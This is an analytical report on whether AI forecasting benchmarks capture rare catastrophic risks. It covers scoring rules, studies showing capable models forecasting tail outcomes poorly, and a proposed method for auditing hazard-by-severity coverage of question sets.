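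Bosse and colleagues report that 29.1% of their questions resolved Yes, a "striking similarity" to the figure of about 30% on Metaculus. Both sets lean towards No to about the same degree, but they ask about quite different subjects. Science, technology, health and biology made up a third of the Metaculus questions in ForecastBench. In FutureSearch's list, the only topic that is clearly about technology is space launches, at 4%, although some medical questions are under regulation.

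FutureSearch's set looks broad compared with Polymarket's. Paleka and colleagues also say that questions written from news cover far more topics than prediction markets do, though they have other problems. Questions about Gaza, Iran and international security make up 23% of FutureSearch's set, a larger share than security questions have on any of the three platforms in the table. So whether models seem to cover a narrower range of subjects than people depends on whose questions theirs are compared with.

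None of these comparisons isolates the model's contribution. Metaculus questions can stay open for years, while FutureSearch's had to resolve within three months, and that difference alone could explain much of the gap in science. The sets also come from different years and use different categories. People also wrote the models' instructions, choosing the news as a source, setting the limits on probability and telling the agent to write for a Metaculus tournament.

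Most of the bias probably comes from the seeds. Four in five were news articles, and the questions' topics match what newspapers were covering. Wang and colleagues' agents also search calendars of scheduled events, and their 287 questions span nine domains, including health and technology, which suggests that the range of subjects depends on the sources. But a model could still add bias. Given an article about an outbreak, it might write a question about the next press conference, where a person would write one about the death toll.

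A fair test would give experienced question writers and a language model the same articles, instructions and resolution deadline. Each would write several short drafts per article, and other people would sort the drafts using a rule like the one above, without knowing who wrote them. If mass harm was missing only from the model's drafts, the bias would come from the model. If almost none of the drafts from either group covered it, the cause would be the news or the instructions, and repeating the test without the probability limits would help show which.

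The test would have to be fairly large, because questions about mass harm are rare. Suppose 3% of the people's drafts and 1% of the model's were about mass harm. An 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would require about 770 drafts from each. FutureSearch averaged 5.6 drafts per article, so that is roughly 140 articles, or somewhat more because drafts from the same article tend to be similar. The drafts wouldn't need resolution criteria or answers, so the people could write them in days. FutureSearch's agents have already written 14,073 drafts, and sorting those by harm would show whether questions about catastrophes were missing from the start or removed in later steps.

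## Why do designers prefer uncertain questions, and what does the preference cost?

Designers prefer questions with uncertain answers because they quickly separate good forecasters from bad ones. A question about an event with a 1% chance nearly always resolves No, so forecasts of 1% and 5% usually get almost the same Brier score. FutureSearch therefore had a sound reason to tell its agents to aim for probabilities between 5% and 95%. But a model can rank high on such questions and still forecast rare events poorly. In one simulated world, the models that did best on uncertain questions tended to do worst on improbable ones.

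### Waiting for a single Yes

If an event has probability *q*, the chance that *n* independent questions about such events all resolve No is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of at least one Yes, a designer needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*)

questions, which for small *q* is roughly 3 divided by *q*.

| True chance of each event | Questions needed for a 95% chance of one Yes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
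| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

FutureSearch's finished set has 1,499 questions. If each had been about an event with a 0.1% chance of happening, there would have been a 22% chance that none resolved Yes.

If no question has resolved Yes, a forecaster who says 0% every time gets the best possible score. With 100 questions that each have a true chance of 1%, this happens 37% of the time, and a forecaster who believes disasters are impossible then beats one who has every probability right. Even one Yes leaves the true rate uncertain, since a single Yes among 299 questions is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.01% to nearly 2%.

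These figures also depend on the questions being independent, which is a poor assumption for catastrophes. A hundred questions could all resolve Yes if a single pandemic occurs and No if it doesn't.

Some comparisons are easier than the table suggests. The sample-size method that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used comes down to about

24.7 × *q*(1 − *q*) / (*p* − *q*)²

questions for telling a forecaster who always gives the true chance *q* from one who always says *p*. If every event has a 1% chance, it takes only about 150 questions to show that 1% is a better forecast than 5%. (The formula is rough here, because 150 questions would produce only one or two Yes answers.) Showing that 1% is better than 2% takes about 2,400. So a large set made up entirely of rare events could expose a forecaster who exaggerates badly, but not one who is wrong by a factor of two.

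### A 5% forecast where 1% is right

The two usual scores treat the same mistake very differently. If the true chance is 1% and the forecast is 5%, the expected cost in Brier score is (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016. The expected cost in logarithmic score, with natural logarithms, is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

which comes to about 0.025 when *q* is 0.01 and *p* is 0.05.

Forecasting 54% where 50% is right also worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0016, because that score depends only on the difference between the two probabilities. It worsens the expected logarithmic score by 0.003, about an eighth as much as forecasting 5% where 1% is right. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, and 5% is five times 1%, while 54% is barely more than 50%. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster would presumably care about the ratio too.

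The difference is sharper for forecasts that are too low:

| Forecast when the true chance is 1% | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |

The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for treating a 1% risk as impossible, but the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty if the event happens. In practice, evaluators cap this penalty. When Lee and colleagues scored forecasts of rare events in computer games, they used the logarithmic score and treated any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. They had noticed that if an event's true chance is 5% or less, any forecast between 0% and 5% worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.0025.

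Paleka and colleagues show that calibration, another common measure, can also mislead. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose a conclave has 100 cardinals, with one question about each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. A lazy forecaster gives each of them 1% and is perfectly calibrated. A better informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecast is more useful but worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten. The informed forecaster does better on both the Brier score, where the average is 14% better (0.0085 against 0.0099), and the logarithmic score, where it is 43% better (0.032 against 0.056).

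### Fifty coin tosses and fifty long shots

Most benchmarks report one average over all their questions, and rare events have little influence on it. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate *b* has an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 at even odds, 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 1%, so for an event with a 1% chance, even perfect foresight improves on the base-rate forecast by only 0.0099 on average.

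Paleka and colleagues consider a benchmark with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only the base rates gets an average Brier score of about 0.149, where lower is better. A second forecaster, who has perfect foresight about the rare events but no special knowledge of the others, averages (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125. A third has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions. This forecaster averages about 0.1 and ranks well ahead of the one who foresaw every rare event.

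A forecaster with little skill can gain as much on the even-odds questions as a forecaster with perfect foresight gains on the rare events. The first forecaster only has to sort the even-odds questions into two equal groups, one where 72% of the events happen and one where 28% do.

The logarithmic score reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. A forecaster can gain at most 0.693 over the base rate at even odds and 0.056 at 1%, a ratio of about 12 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 for the Brier score.

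Questions about rare events barely affect a model's average score in a question set of realistic size. Suppose 75 of FutureSearch's 1,499 questions had been about events with a 1% chance, and a model improved its forecasts on all 75 from 5% to 1%. Its average Brier score would fall by 0.00008. The gap between the two best models in FutureSearch's first test was 0.015, nearly 190 times as large. A designer who wants to rank models therefore has a strong reason to replace those 75 questions with uncertain ones.

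Collecting questions only about disasters that happened would make things worse, because whoever predicted extreme events most often would score best. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Sebastian Lerch and others on this problem, known as the "forecaster's dilemma."

### When most recorded disasters are mistakes

Errors in recording outcomes can ruin a set of questions about rare events, but they do less harm to a set of uncertain questions. Suppose a set has 10,000 questions about events that each have a 0.5% chance of happening, and the wrong answer is recorded 1% of the time. About 50 of the events would happen, and about 100 others would be wrongly recorded as having happened.

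| | Recorded as Yes | Recorded as No |
|---|---|---|
| 50 events that happened | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| 9,950 events that didn't | 99.5 | 9,850.5 |

Two thirds of the 149 recorded Yes answers (99.5) are errors. If 30% of the events had happened, the same error rate would make only about 2% of the recorded Yes answers wrong. An error rate of 1% is optimistic, since FutureSearch's own resolvers probably got about 5% of answers wrong.

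The errors also change which forecast scores best. The recorded rate in the table is 1.49%, so a forecast of 1.5% will beat the true chance of 0.5% under either score. The logarithmic score is especially sensitive to these errors. If a forecaster correctly gives a 0.1% chance and the resolver wrongly records a Yes, the penalty is 6.9, which equals the total penalty for the same forecast on about 6,900 correctly recorded No answers.

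Paleka and colleagues calculate how a forecaster could respond. One option is to clamp forecasts, which means raising every probability below some limit *t* to *t* and lowering every probability above 1 − *t* to 1 − *t*. If the error rate is *n*, the limit that gives the best expected logarithmic score is

*t* = 2*n* / (1 + 2*n*).

The proof assumes that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that errors are equally likely in both directions whatever the question. Events with true chances between 0 and *t* have an average chance of *t*/2, so resolvers will record a Yes for a share *n* + (1 − 2*n*)*t*/2 of them. That share is the best single forecast for the whole group, and setting it equal to *t* gives the formula.

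With an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 2%. With 5%, it is 9.1%. A forecaster who follows this strategy gives the same probability to a one-in-fifty event and a one-in-a-million event. The gain is tiny, about 0.0002 per question at an error rate of 1%, but developers who train models on tens of thousands of noisy answers could still push them in that direction. (Clamping isn't even the best response. A forecaster who knows the error rate should report *n* + (1 − 2*n*)*p*, which never falls below *n*.)

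The formula wouldn't apply to a set made up mostly of rare events, because the true probabilities aren't spread evenly. Errors also aren't equally likely for every question, since a resolver is far more likely to be wrong about whether an inspection was missed than about whether a pandemic occurred.

### What a single threshold leaves out

The designers' preference makes sense for ranking forecasters on yes-or-no questions. But a yes-or-no question about a quantity, such as the number of cases in an epidemic, covers only one threshold, and the size of a catastrophe matters as much as whether it crosses a threshold.

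An evaluator can instead ask for a full distribution and score it with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let *F*(*z*) be the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of *z* or less, and let *y* be the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*,

where 1[*z* ≥ *y*] is 1 if *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be *z* or less?" CRPS adds up that score over every possible threshold, and lower is better.

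Suppose an epidemic causes 1,000 cases. Two forecasters gave a 90% chance to exactly 1,000, but one put the remaining 10% on 10,000 cases and the other put it on 1,000,000. If they were asked whether there would be more than 5,000 cases, both would say 10% and get a Brier score of 0.01. Their CRPS values are 0.01 × 9,000 = 90 and 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990. CRPS therefore reflects how far their extreme estimates are from the outcome, which a yes-or-no question can't measure.

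### More capable models, worse distributions

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested whether models that do well on yes-or-no questions also produce good distributions. They used 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, though not every model in every test. They measured general ability with an Epoch AI index based on many benchmarks. For each test they report a rank correlation between ability and accuracy, which is +1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

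The main test used an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, trade and fight. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60 and gave the models a report of about 350 lines on its state. The models then forecast each civilisation's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score up to 210 turns later. For each quantity, they gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, from which the researchers calculated the CRPS. The models also answered yes-or-no questions about the same games.

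More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions (correlation +0.45). On the full distributions, they did better 30 turns ahead (+0.67) but worse 210 turns ahead (−0.42).

The difference in subject matter between the two kinds of question was not the only cause. Merrill and colleagues converted the percentiles for the four quantities that often fall during a game into yes-or-no forecasts, using the median outcome as the threshold. More capable models did better on these yes-or-no forecasts (+0.50) but worse when the same answers were scored by CRPS (−0.51).

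To find the cause, the team simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Each day's new infections are proportional to the number of susceptible people times the number infected, so cases grow faster and faster at first. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%. The language models saw only the first 60 days, as an unlabelled list of numbers, so they had no warning of the measure. More capable models again produced worse distributions (−0.62).

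In the linear control, the same kind of sudden fall followed a straight-line rise. More capable models did better on this control (+0.61), and also when the fall was permanent (+0.70), so a sudden fall alone doesn't produce the effect. Accelerating growth without a fall might also matter, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

For a real example that they hadn't chosen for its outcome, they used weekly measles counts from American states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. The counts formed 1,339 series, each covering one state in one season. The models received 12 weeks of cases, starting from the late-summer low.

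| Forecasts | How far ahead | Correlation between ability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Game, yes or no | All horizons | +0.45 |
| Game, full distribution | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Game, full distribution | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Artificial epidemics | 210 days | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a crash | 210 days | +0.61 |
| Measles | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

The measles forecasts also show how easily a benchmark could miss this. Merrill and colleagues converted them into yes-or-no forecasts at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. More capable models did better at every threshold. The researchers didn't test thresholds above the 90th percentile, where a catastrophic epidemic would lie.

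### Too high when growth broke, too low on average

More capable models raised their upper estimates to match accelerating growth, while their lower estimates stayed about as accurate as those of weaker models. When growth broke down, the upper estimates were far too high, and the CRPS penalized them for the full size of the miss. Treasuries, for example, fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games. Lee and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the game benchmark, about half of treasury outcomes at the longest horizons were below the 10th percentile a model had given, when only a tenth should have been.

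On average, though, upper estimates were too low. An outcome should be below a forecaster's 90th percentile 90% of the time. At the longest horizon, this happened only 61% of the time for the four quantities that often fall during a game, and for measles 16 weeks ahead, only 21% of the time. More capable models came closer to 90% in both cases, but when their upper estimates were too high, they could be too high by an enormous amount.

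The paper's explanation is that outcomes usually stay near the middle estimate, so raising the upper estimate usually worsens the score. That doesn't fit the measles figures, where nearly four in five outcomes were above the 90th percentile. A few absurd forecasts are a better explanation. On measles, models such as o4-mini had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while three Mistral models averaged about 400. More capable models may score worse partly because they occasionally make absurd forecasts.

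That is still a serious fault in a forecaster of disasters, and knowing the history doesn't always prevent it. When asked directly about 12 periods of hyperinflation, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. But the link between greater ability and worse forecasts was no weaker when the models were told which country's prices they were forecasting. In a forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it followed the trend anyway and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

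Training a raw model to be an assistant also seems to contribute. In a separate test with two sizes of Llama 3.1, this training made the CRPS at least ten times worse on 41% of artificial epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never made the CRPS that much worse for either model on series that grew in a straight line without a crash.

There are several reasons for caution:

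- The correlations rest on fewer than 30 models, many of them close relatives. The 95% interval for the main game result runs from −0.72 to −0.02. Without the three Mistral models, the measles correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20, which could easily be chance.
- In the tests on epidemics and measles, the models saw only bare numbers, and nearly all of them ran with little or no reasoning. A single sentence saying that the series showed a communicable disease weakened the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.
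- The researchers chose their examples from COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because growth had broken there, so these can't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such effect.

### Newer models

In November 2026, the same group published results for 24 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. More capable models now produced better distributions in the strategy game, with a correlation of +0.59. Lee and colleagues found a positive correlation at every horizon up to 150 turns ahead, whereas the May study had found −0.36 at 150 turns. In a new set of artificial epidemics, the correlation was +0.75, or +0.67 when the models also had to account for a vaccination campaign.

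This weakens the claim that greater ability makes distributions worse but doesn't fully refute it, because the tests differ in important ways. The new game questions leave out treasuries, which had shown the strongest effect, and add many counts that can only rise, such as cities captured. In the new epidemics, the models received a report with the disease's parameters and advance notice of any vaccination, whereas in May the measure that ended the growth had come as a surprise.

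Upper estimates in the game were still too low on average. In forecasts made 150 turns ahead, 56% of outcomes exceeded the estimated 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. A simple rule that added the changes seen in other games to a quantity's current value beat every model by a wide margin.

The new models set the upper end of their numerical estimates too low, but they overestimated the probability of rare events on yes-or-no questions, as described earlier in the discussion of FutureSearch's unused filter. Their forecasts of a disaster could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether the question was yes-or-no or numerical.

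### What a high score says about rare catastrophes

The most direct evidence comes from comparing how Lee and colleagues' 24 models ranked on yes-or-no questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95% and on those with true probabilities of 5% or below. The two rankings largely agreed in the city game, with a correlation of +0.76, but were nearly opposite in the strategy game, with a correlation of −0.70.

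| Model | Rank on uncertain questions, strategy game | Rank on rare events, strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 23 | 2 |

GPT-5 Nano's high rank on rare events probably doesn't mean it understood them better than nearly every other model. Some models gave low probabilities to almost everything in the strategy game, which helped them when the true chance was 2% and hurt them when it was 60%. A model can therefore rank well on rare events because it habitually gives low probabilities, or badly because it habitually hedges. Telling these habits from skill requires questions about both rare and likelier events.

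The two games also differ in how well the models predicted them. On uncertain questions, 23 of the 24 models did better than a constant forecast of 50% in the city game, but none did in the strategy game. Perhaps skill on uncertain questions carries over to rare events only in subjects that a model can predict reasonably well. Two games aren't enough to establish that, and it's hard to say which of them an engineered pandemic resembles more.

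Even in the city game, changing the prompt affected forecasts of rare events much more than forecasts on uncertain questions. The researchers asked eight models the same questions either one at a time or 50 to a prompt. Asking them together cut the average penalty (the base-2 logarithmic score) from 0.241 to 0.100 bits on rare events, and from 0.078 to 0.067 on uncertain questions. When asked a single question, some models often answered exactly 0.65, which was also an example in the instructions. Leaving those answers out lowers the one-question penalty on rare events only to 0.208 bits, so most of the gap remains. A benchmark of uncertain questions would therefore show only a small effect from a prompt change that more than doubles the penalty on rare events.

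The team also tested all 24 models on 206 statements about how the city game works. Among models of similar general ability, those that knew more about the game forecast its uncertain events better (a correlation of 0.59), but they had hardly any advantage on its rare ones (0.12).

A high score on mid-range questions is good evidence that a model can find and weigh relevant facts, which forecasting catastrophes also requires. It is weak evidence that the model can distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk, and even weaker evidence that it can estimate how severe a catastrophe could be. Before relying on a model's 1% forecast for an engineered pandemic, people would want to see its record on many other improbable events, preferably in biology. A benchmark designed to keep probabilities between 5% and 95% includes very few such events.

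## How could coverage of tail risks be measured?

To find the gaps in a question set, an auditor needs a list of dangers drawn up independently of the questions, because the questions alone don't show what is missing. The auditor can then check which dangers on the list the questions cover, and at what severity.

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, came closest to such an audit. They compared 194,955 questions from six AI benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Three of the 13 capabilities, including the ability to evade human oversight, had no questions at all. The same approach should work for forecasting questions, with hazards in place of capabilities. Much of the procedure below is established practice elsewhere, but some of it is a new and untested proposal:

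| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| List hazards with their likelihood and impact | Established in government risk registers |
| Have two people classify texts by written rules | Established in the social sciences |
| Check a model's classifications against people's | Established |
| Count a benchmark's questions on each risk | Established for AI safety benchmarks |
| Classify forecasting questions by hazard, severity and type | New proposal |
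| Weight coverage by probability or expected harm | New proposal |
| Track tail questions through each filter | New proposal |
| Give people and models the same seeds, with and without probability limits | New proposal |

### Choosing a list of hazards

The *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026) has 95 entries on the most serious risks to the country, from floods to attacks on satellites. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) explains how officials rate each risk's likelihood and impact on five-level scales. They rate the impact of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen as "catastrophic", the highest level, and put the chance of one occurring within five years at 5–25%.

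The register covers national emergencies well but global catastrophes poorly. Each entry describes a reasonable worst case, which by definition leaves out "highly unlikely extremes". The government also doesn't publish some sensitive risks. The register treats AI as a "chronic" risk that makes other dangers worse, so it gives AI no separate likelihood score. In February, Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Jarvis cited the existing treatment of AI as a chronic risk, which the July edition kept.

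*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US government, examines much larger disasters. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It leaves out conventional war. The study gives likelihoods where the evidence allows, but it describes the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as "deeply uncertain" and reports estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. Its most precise figures are for asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are among the least likely of these hazards.

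Samotsvety's 2024 list is the easiest to use because it gives nearly every hazard a probability over the same ten years. Its 16 entries range from war to alien invasion. The forecasters didn't estimate nuclear war or famine separately, though they say they would have with more energy. Some entries also overlap. For example, the use of an AI-designed biological weapon in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. Several forecasters cite Metaculus probabilities in their reasoning, so the list isn't fully independent of existing question sets, and using it to judge Metaculus would be partly circular.

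A hazard can also be missing from a set of questions because people thought it too dangerous to discuss. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament left pathogens out of the main event because their funders worried about spreading harmful information. Hadshar explains that forecasters gave probabilities for pathogen risks in a single round afterwards.

For global catastrophes, the best starting point is probably Samotsvety's list of hazards, with nuclear war added from RAND's list. For disasters that kill thousands, a national risk register is better. The auditor should finalize the list before reading any questions, to avoid being tempted to drop hazards that the questions don't cover.

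### Crossing hazards with severity

Events that share a hazard's name can differ widely in likelihood and severity. Samotsvety puts the chance of a volcanic eruption killing a million people within ten years at 1%. Willis and colleagues give an annual chance of 0.0067% for a supereruption, or about 0.07% over ten years, so the first event is about 15 times as likely as the second. The range is even wider for asteroids. One about 30 metres wide, which could devastate a city, arrives roughly every 100 years, and one 3,000 metres wide arrives roughly every 10 million years.

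The auditor should therefore draw a grid with a row for each hazard and a column for each level of severity. Four hazards and the three levels introduced at the start (a million deaths, a tenth of humanity, extinction) would make 12 cells. A fourth level at 1,000 deaths is useful because many question sets may have no questions about higher levels.

A question covers only the severity level set in its criteria. If it asks whether a pandemic will kill at least a million people, a Yes could mean two million deaths or a billion.

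The auditor has to convert hazards' probabilities to the same time period before comparing them. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines likelihood as the chance that the worst case happens at least once within the assessment period. That period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for deliberate attacks. If the risk is constant, a 1% chance over two years is about 2.5% over five.

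### Classifying each question

For each question, a coder (the person who classifies it) records five things:

- **Hazard:** every hazard on the list that the question concerns, or "other" with a short description.
- **Severity:** the least harm that the more harmful answer would guarantee.
- **Type:** whether the question asks about the catastrophe, a precursor to it, or neither.
- **Window:** the period in which the event has to happen.
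- **Usability:** whether somebody could resolve the question, and whether research could improve a forecast on it.

The severity rule matters most, because titles can mislead. This is how it would apply to some questions discussed earlier:

| Question | Hazard | Least harm guaranteed by a Yes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an engineered pathogen kill a million people? (invented) | Biological weapons | A million deaths | Catastrophe |
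| Will battles in Yemen kill at least 10,000 people this year? | War | 10,000 deaths | Catastrophe, at the lowest level |
| Will China invade, blockade or attack Taiwan? | War | No deaths | Precursor |
| Will a NATO country shoot down a crewed Russian aircraft? | War | No deaths | Precursor |
| Will there be at least 15 named Atlantic storms? | Other | No deaths | Neither |

A pandemic question with a 78-day window covers only about 2% of a ten-year period of risk, so an auditor could report coverage separately for questions that last months and questions that last years.

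Two people should classify the questions without consulting each other. The usual measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers want at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80.

A high alpha is hard to reach when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 1,000 questions as being about a catastrophe, and 6 of the questions they mark are the same. They disagree on 8 questions, so they agree on 99.2%. But if each had marked 10 questions at random, they would disagree on only about 2%, so alpha is 1 − 0.8/1.98, or 0.60. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found the same problem in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which reclassified texts from 14 political science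 studies. In four of the studies, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, people agreed on more than 85% of texts, but alpha was below 0.45.

Better rules greatly improve agreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one study's vague instructions, with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some texts remain ambiguous even with better rules, so the researchers suggest reporting a range, counting every ambiguous text as a no for the lower figure and as a yes for the upper. For the hand count of FutureSearch's 60 printed examples, the share of precursors would be 12% to 18%.

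### Can a model do the classifying?

For large sets of questions, a language model would have to do most of the reading. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, tested 46 models on invented interviews about the needs of refugees. Several matched experienced human coders overall, but the models varied in how well they recognised fears about safety and needs that people expressed indirectly. Some models might similarly fail to recognise precursor questions, which often don't mention the catastrophe.

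Good average agreement can also hide failure on the few questions that matter most. Prandi and colleagues checked their model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, against experts on 597 questions. Agreement on capabilities was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha. But in the whole collection, the model found only 17 questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. At that rate, a sample of 597 would contain, on average, 0.05 such questions, so the check could hardly test whether the model recognises them.

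An auditor could test how often the model misses questions about catastrophes by writing 50 of them and hiding them in the set. If the model flags all 50, its true miss rate on similar questions is probably below 6%. The test will be too easy unless some of the hidden questions are hard to recognize, such as technically worded questions about precursors to a catastrophe.

The model will also raise false alarms. Suppose 14 of the 1,417 questions that Liptay and colleagues kept are about catastrophes, and the model wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That would be 28 false alarms, twice the number of questions about catastrophes. People should therefore read every question the model flags, which here would be about 42.

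People should also read a random sample of the questions that aren't flagged. If a random 300 include none about a tail risk, such questions probably make up at most about 1% of the group sampled. (If the true share were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.) By the same reasoning, if a random 300 of FutureSearch's 1,499 questions included none, there could plausibly be up to 13 among the rest. For OpenForesight's 52,183 training questions, there could be more than 500. A sample can show that tail-risk questions are rare but not that there are none, so people should read the smaller sets in full.

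### Estimating how likely each event was

Outcomes can't show how likely each event was, so the auditor needs several forecasters to estimate the probabilities without knowing what happened.

The median or the geometric mean of the odds is a better way for the auditor to combine the estimates than the average, because one high forecast can raise the average enough to take a question out of the tail. Suppose five forecasters give 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 30%. The average is 6.7%, while the median is 1%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Samotsvety usually uses, corresponds to a probability of 1.3%.

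Language models are poor judges of these probabilities because they tend to overestimate how likely rare events are. In both games that Lee and colleagues used, a forecaster who said 5% every time would have outscored every model on those events, but would have to know that the events were rare, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Taking the median of several models doesn't remove an error that they all share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines such shared errors, comparing three models on 568 Metaculus questions.

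Experienced human forecasters should estimate the probabilities wherever possible, starting from base rates. They only need to forecast a random sample of the questions. If they forecast 400 and put 5% of them in the tail, the true share of the whole set is probably between 3% and 7%, leaving aside the forecasters' own errors.

### Four measures

Let *c* be 1 for a cell of the grid that has at least one usable question about the catastrophe, and 0 for a cell that has none. With *N* cells, plain coverage is

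*C* = Σ*c* / *N*.

Plain coverage treats an asteroid strike and a world war as equally important. Weighted coverage gives each cell a weight *w*:

*C*ᵥᵥ = Σ*wc* / Σ*w*.

The weight can be the probability of the event, or its expected harm, which is the probability times the average number of deaths if it happens. In a grid with several severity levels, each cell's probability should be the chance that the death toll falls between its threshold and the next one up. Otherwise a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is also counted in the cell for disasters that kill a million people.

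One measure of coverage is the share of questions in each probability band. Useful bands might be below 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–5%, 5–95% and above 95%. This doesn't measure harm, so a set could do well with questions about improbable but harmless events, such as unlikely tennis awards.

The last measure is relative survival, which compares how tail questions and other questions fare at each stage of the process:

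*R* = (share of tail questions that pass) / (share of other questions that pass).

If *R* is 1, the stage treats both alike. If it is 0.25, tail questions are four times less likely to get through.

Precursor questions should have a separate coverage score, because a set can include questions about precursors to a war but none about the war itself, as FutureSearch's printed examples do.

### A worked example

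Take four of Samotsvety's hazards: war (23%), natural pandemics (22%), AI (10%) and biological weapons (2.2%). Each figure is the chance of more than a million deaths in a single year within the next ten years. A set with questions about only the first two has a plain coverage of 50%. Weighted by probability, its coverage is

(23 + 22) / (23 + 22 + 10 + 2.2) = 79%.

By the same weights, FutureSearch's printed examples would score 40% for precursors, since they include precursors to war but not to the other three.

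The 23% for war comes from Samotsvety's summary table, while the detailed section gives 25%. The table's range starts at 18%, but the section lists no forecast below 20%, so it may be missing one forecaster. Combining the five forecasts listed there with one of 18% does give 23%. The coverage rounds to 79% with either figure.

Severity matters far more. The table below adds the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters for 2100. They didn't forecast war as a whole, so the table uses nuclear war instead, and it uses engineered pathogens in place of biological weapons. The last column gives a minimum for expected harm, assuming that any catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity. For AI, that is 0.1 × (2.13% − 0.38%) + 0.38%, or about 0.56% of humanity.

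| Hazard | A million deaths in a year, within ten years | Over a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | Extinction, by 2100 | Expected share of humanity killed, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 4% | 0.074% | 0.47% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.10% |
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.56% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| **Coverage from the first two hazards** | **79%** | **63%** | **16%** | **47%** |

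(The last three columns assume that the set has questions about war and natural pandemics at those higher levels too. If its questions stop at a million deaths, its coverage there is zero.)

The same two hazards make up most of the risk of a million deaths but less than a fifth of the risk of extinction. A designer who cares mainly about extinction would start by adding questions about AI, while one who cares mainly about events that kill a million people would start with war.

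### When the weights are in dispute

The tournament's AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, much higher than the superforecasters' figures. Using the experts' figures lowers coverage by expected harm from 47% to 12%. The set in the example covers 93% of the risk of a million deaths if we use the lowest of Samotsvety's forecasts for AI (1%), and 52% if we use the highest (40%).

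No single weighted figure deserves much trust, so an auditor should publish the grid, the unweighted coverage, and the weighted coverage under at least two sets of estimates. Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If one question set covers every cell that another covers and at least one more, it can't score lower under any weights.

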